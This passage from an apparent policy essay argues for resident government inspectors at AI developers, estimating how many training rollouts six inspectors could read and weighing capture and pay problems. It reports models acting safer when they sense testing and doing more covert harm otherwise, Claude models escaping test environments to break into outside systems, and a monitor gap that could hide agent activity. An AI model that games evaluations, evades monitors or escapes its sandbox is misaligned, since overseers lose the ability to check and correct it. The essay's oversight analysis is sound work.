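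These percentages come from different tests and can't be compared directly. In another set of tests, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models extremely rarely wrote about being tested, though it considered it likely that they were aware without saying so. Researchers also disagree about how much awareness affects behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on openly available models in which written awareness had little effect on answers, and work on Kimi K2.5 in which it made the model refuse harmful requests more often. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the awareness. When awareness does affect behavior, it mostly makes models look safer than they are.

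A resident inspector can watch models doing the company's ordinary work, much as engineers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. This advantage may not last. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Publishing inspection methods could make the problem worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes work in which models trained on documents about the design of evaluations scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. An inspectorate might therefore have to publish its findings in full but keep some of its methods secret.

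### One training run, six inspectors

Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people for four months. Suppose a government team of the same size watches one large run of reinforcement learning for that long. Allowing for leave, each inspector works about 80 days. Suppose also that each reads for four hours a day, spends the rest on interviews, tests and writing, and needs ten minutes to read one rollout, the record of a single attempt by the model at a task. The team can then read

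6 × 80 × 4 = 1,920 hours

1,920 × 6 rollouts an hour = 11,520 rollouts

For comparison, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. The six inspectors could have read about 8 per cent of those transcripts. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, their chance of coming across any of the four by reading at random would have been

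1 − (1 − 0.082)⁴ = about 29 per cent

A large training run would leave far more to read. If it produced ten million rollouts, a figure assumed here to show the scale, the team would read about one in 870. If the model tried to hide something from its developers in one rollout in 10,000, the run would contain 1,000 examples, and the team would have a 68 per cent chance of reading at least one. At one in 100,000, there would be 100 examples and an 11 per cent chance. To catch the model, the team would also have to recognise what it was doing in the rollout they read.

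Software would help the team find many more of the real examples. Suppose an automated monitor catches 80 per cent of the 1,000 examples and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless rollouts. It would produce about 100,800 flags, 800 of them real. The team could still read only 11,520 flags, but about 91 of those would be real, compared with about one in a random sample of rollouts of the same size.

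The company probably built the monitor. If the monitor misses a whole class of behaviour, as Anthropic's missed relabelled traffic, the team will not find the gap by reading its flags, so it should spend part of its time on a random sample drawn from every stage of the run. Splitting its time evenly between the flags and the sample would find about 46 of the flagged cases and give a 44 per cent chance that the sample includes one. The team would also need time to look for activity missing from the records, and to review changes to the monitors and decisions to continue after a warning.

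None of this includes the company's messages. If a thousand employees each posted 20 messages a day, they would write 1.6 million over 80 days, and skimming them at ten seconds each would take more than 4,400 hours. The team also could not watch the run continuously, because staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week.

Inspectors' time is as limited as the amount they can read. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that a bank examination can occupy up to twelve people for six to twelve weeks, or 72 to 144 person-weeks if all twelve take part. Six inspectors have about 100 person-weeks in a four-month run, so one such examination could take up all their time. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026.

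Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Checking need not be faster than building, since the two can overlap. They worry more about what they call review debt, which builds up when a company starts the next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. Resident inspectors would at least not have to renegotiate access and relearn the systems each time.

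### Friends, salaries and the national interest

The people qualified to inspect AI companies often know one another. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. Moving inspectors between companies would not separate them from their friends, just as moving them along the Louisiana coast would not have helped MMS.

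Some evaluators also have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI catastrophes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked evaluators for these ties. The ties make an inspector less likely to adopt a company's outlook, but companies and politicians can use them to dismiss the findings. Teams that also included inspectors from nuclear or banking regulators would help with both problems. These inspectors would know less about models but would have no old friends at the company.

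Low pay narrows the pool of candidates further. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. People who accept the lower salary may be those the companies did not want, or those who care most about the danger. The government office that tests models has little room to pay more. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Six inspectors costing $1 million each would take 60 per cent of the $10 million.

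The government may also want the industry to win. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The White House's statement promised "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology, and an inspector who recommends stopping a run is asking his superiors to risk that leadership.

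*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes the inverse of capture, in which the regulator itself is the threat. This can happen without any company asking for anything, so Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would not cover it, and neither cooling-off periods nor rotation would help. The Minerals Management Service had the same problem when it earned money from the drilling it policed. A director with a fixed term and a legal duty to publish findings by a deadline would be better protection, because officials who wanted to bury a finding would have to break the law openly.

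### Reasons to expect better

The five cases are a biased sample. People know about them because something exploded, collapsed or leaked, or because someone made recordings. When an inspector notices a failing valve and gets it repaired, the result is a line in a routine report rather than an investigation. The cases are good evidence of how oversight fails, but not of how often it does.

Studies of banking suggest that inspection usually does some good. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference presentation, summarises two papers. One finds that supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, that examinations make banks recognise losses sooner, and that earlier intervention lowers the cost of closing a bank but tightens credit. The other, which directly supports embedded oversight, finds that examiners add non-public information, and that this information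 is more valuable when they work on site and are close to the bank.

Both papers concern banks, where accounts follow standard rules and a failure is easy to define. AI inspectors have neither advantage. A good supervisory record across many banks is also weak evidence about the largest ones, which frontier developers resemble more closely. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, recalls that regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in spring 2023, respectively the third, fourth and second largest bank failures in American history.

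Some evidence comes from AI itself. METR described the flaw in Anthropic's traffic labels as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems, and one person found it within three weeks. No one can know whether an agent would ever have used the flaw to escape notice, so this may be one of the accidents that leave no record. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development, and the dates support this.

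Unlike the New York Fed's examiners, the evaluators of 2026 can also publish their findings. A government team could easily lose that ability, since officials who handle trade secrets and classified material usually work under strict confidentiality, and CAISI has already become less public about its work. Resident inspectors would be better placed than METR to make a company act, but if they failed to, outsiders would have a harder time finding out. That is a reason to keep the independent evaluators on site after the officials arrive.
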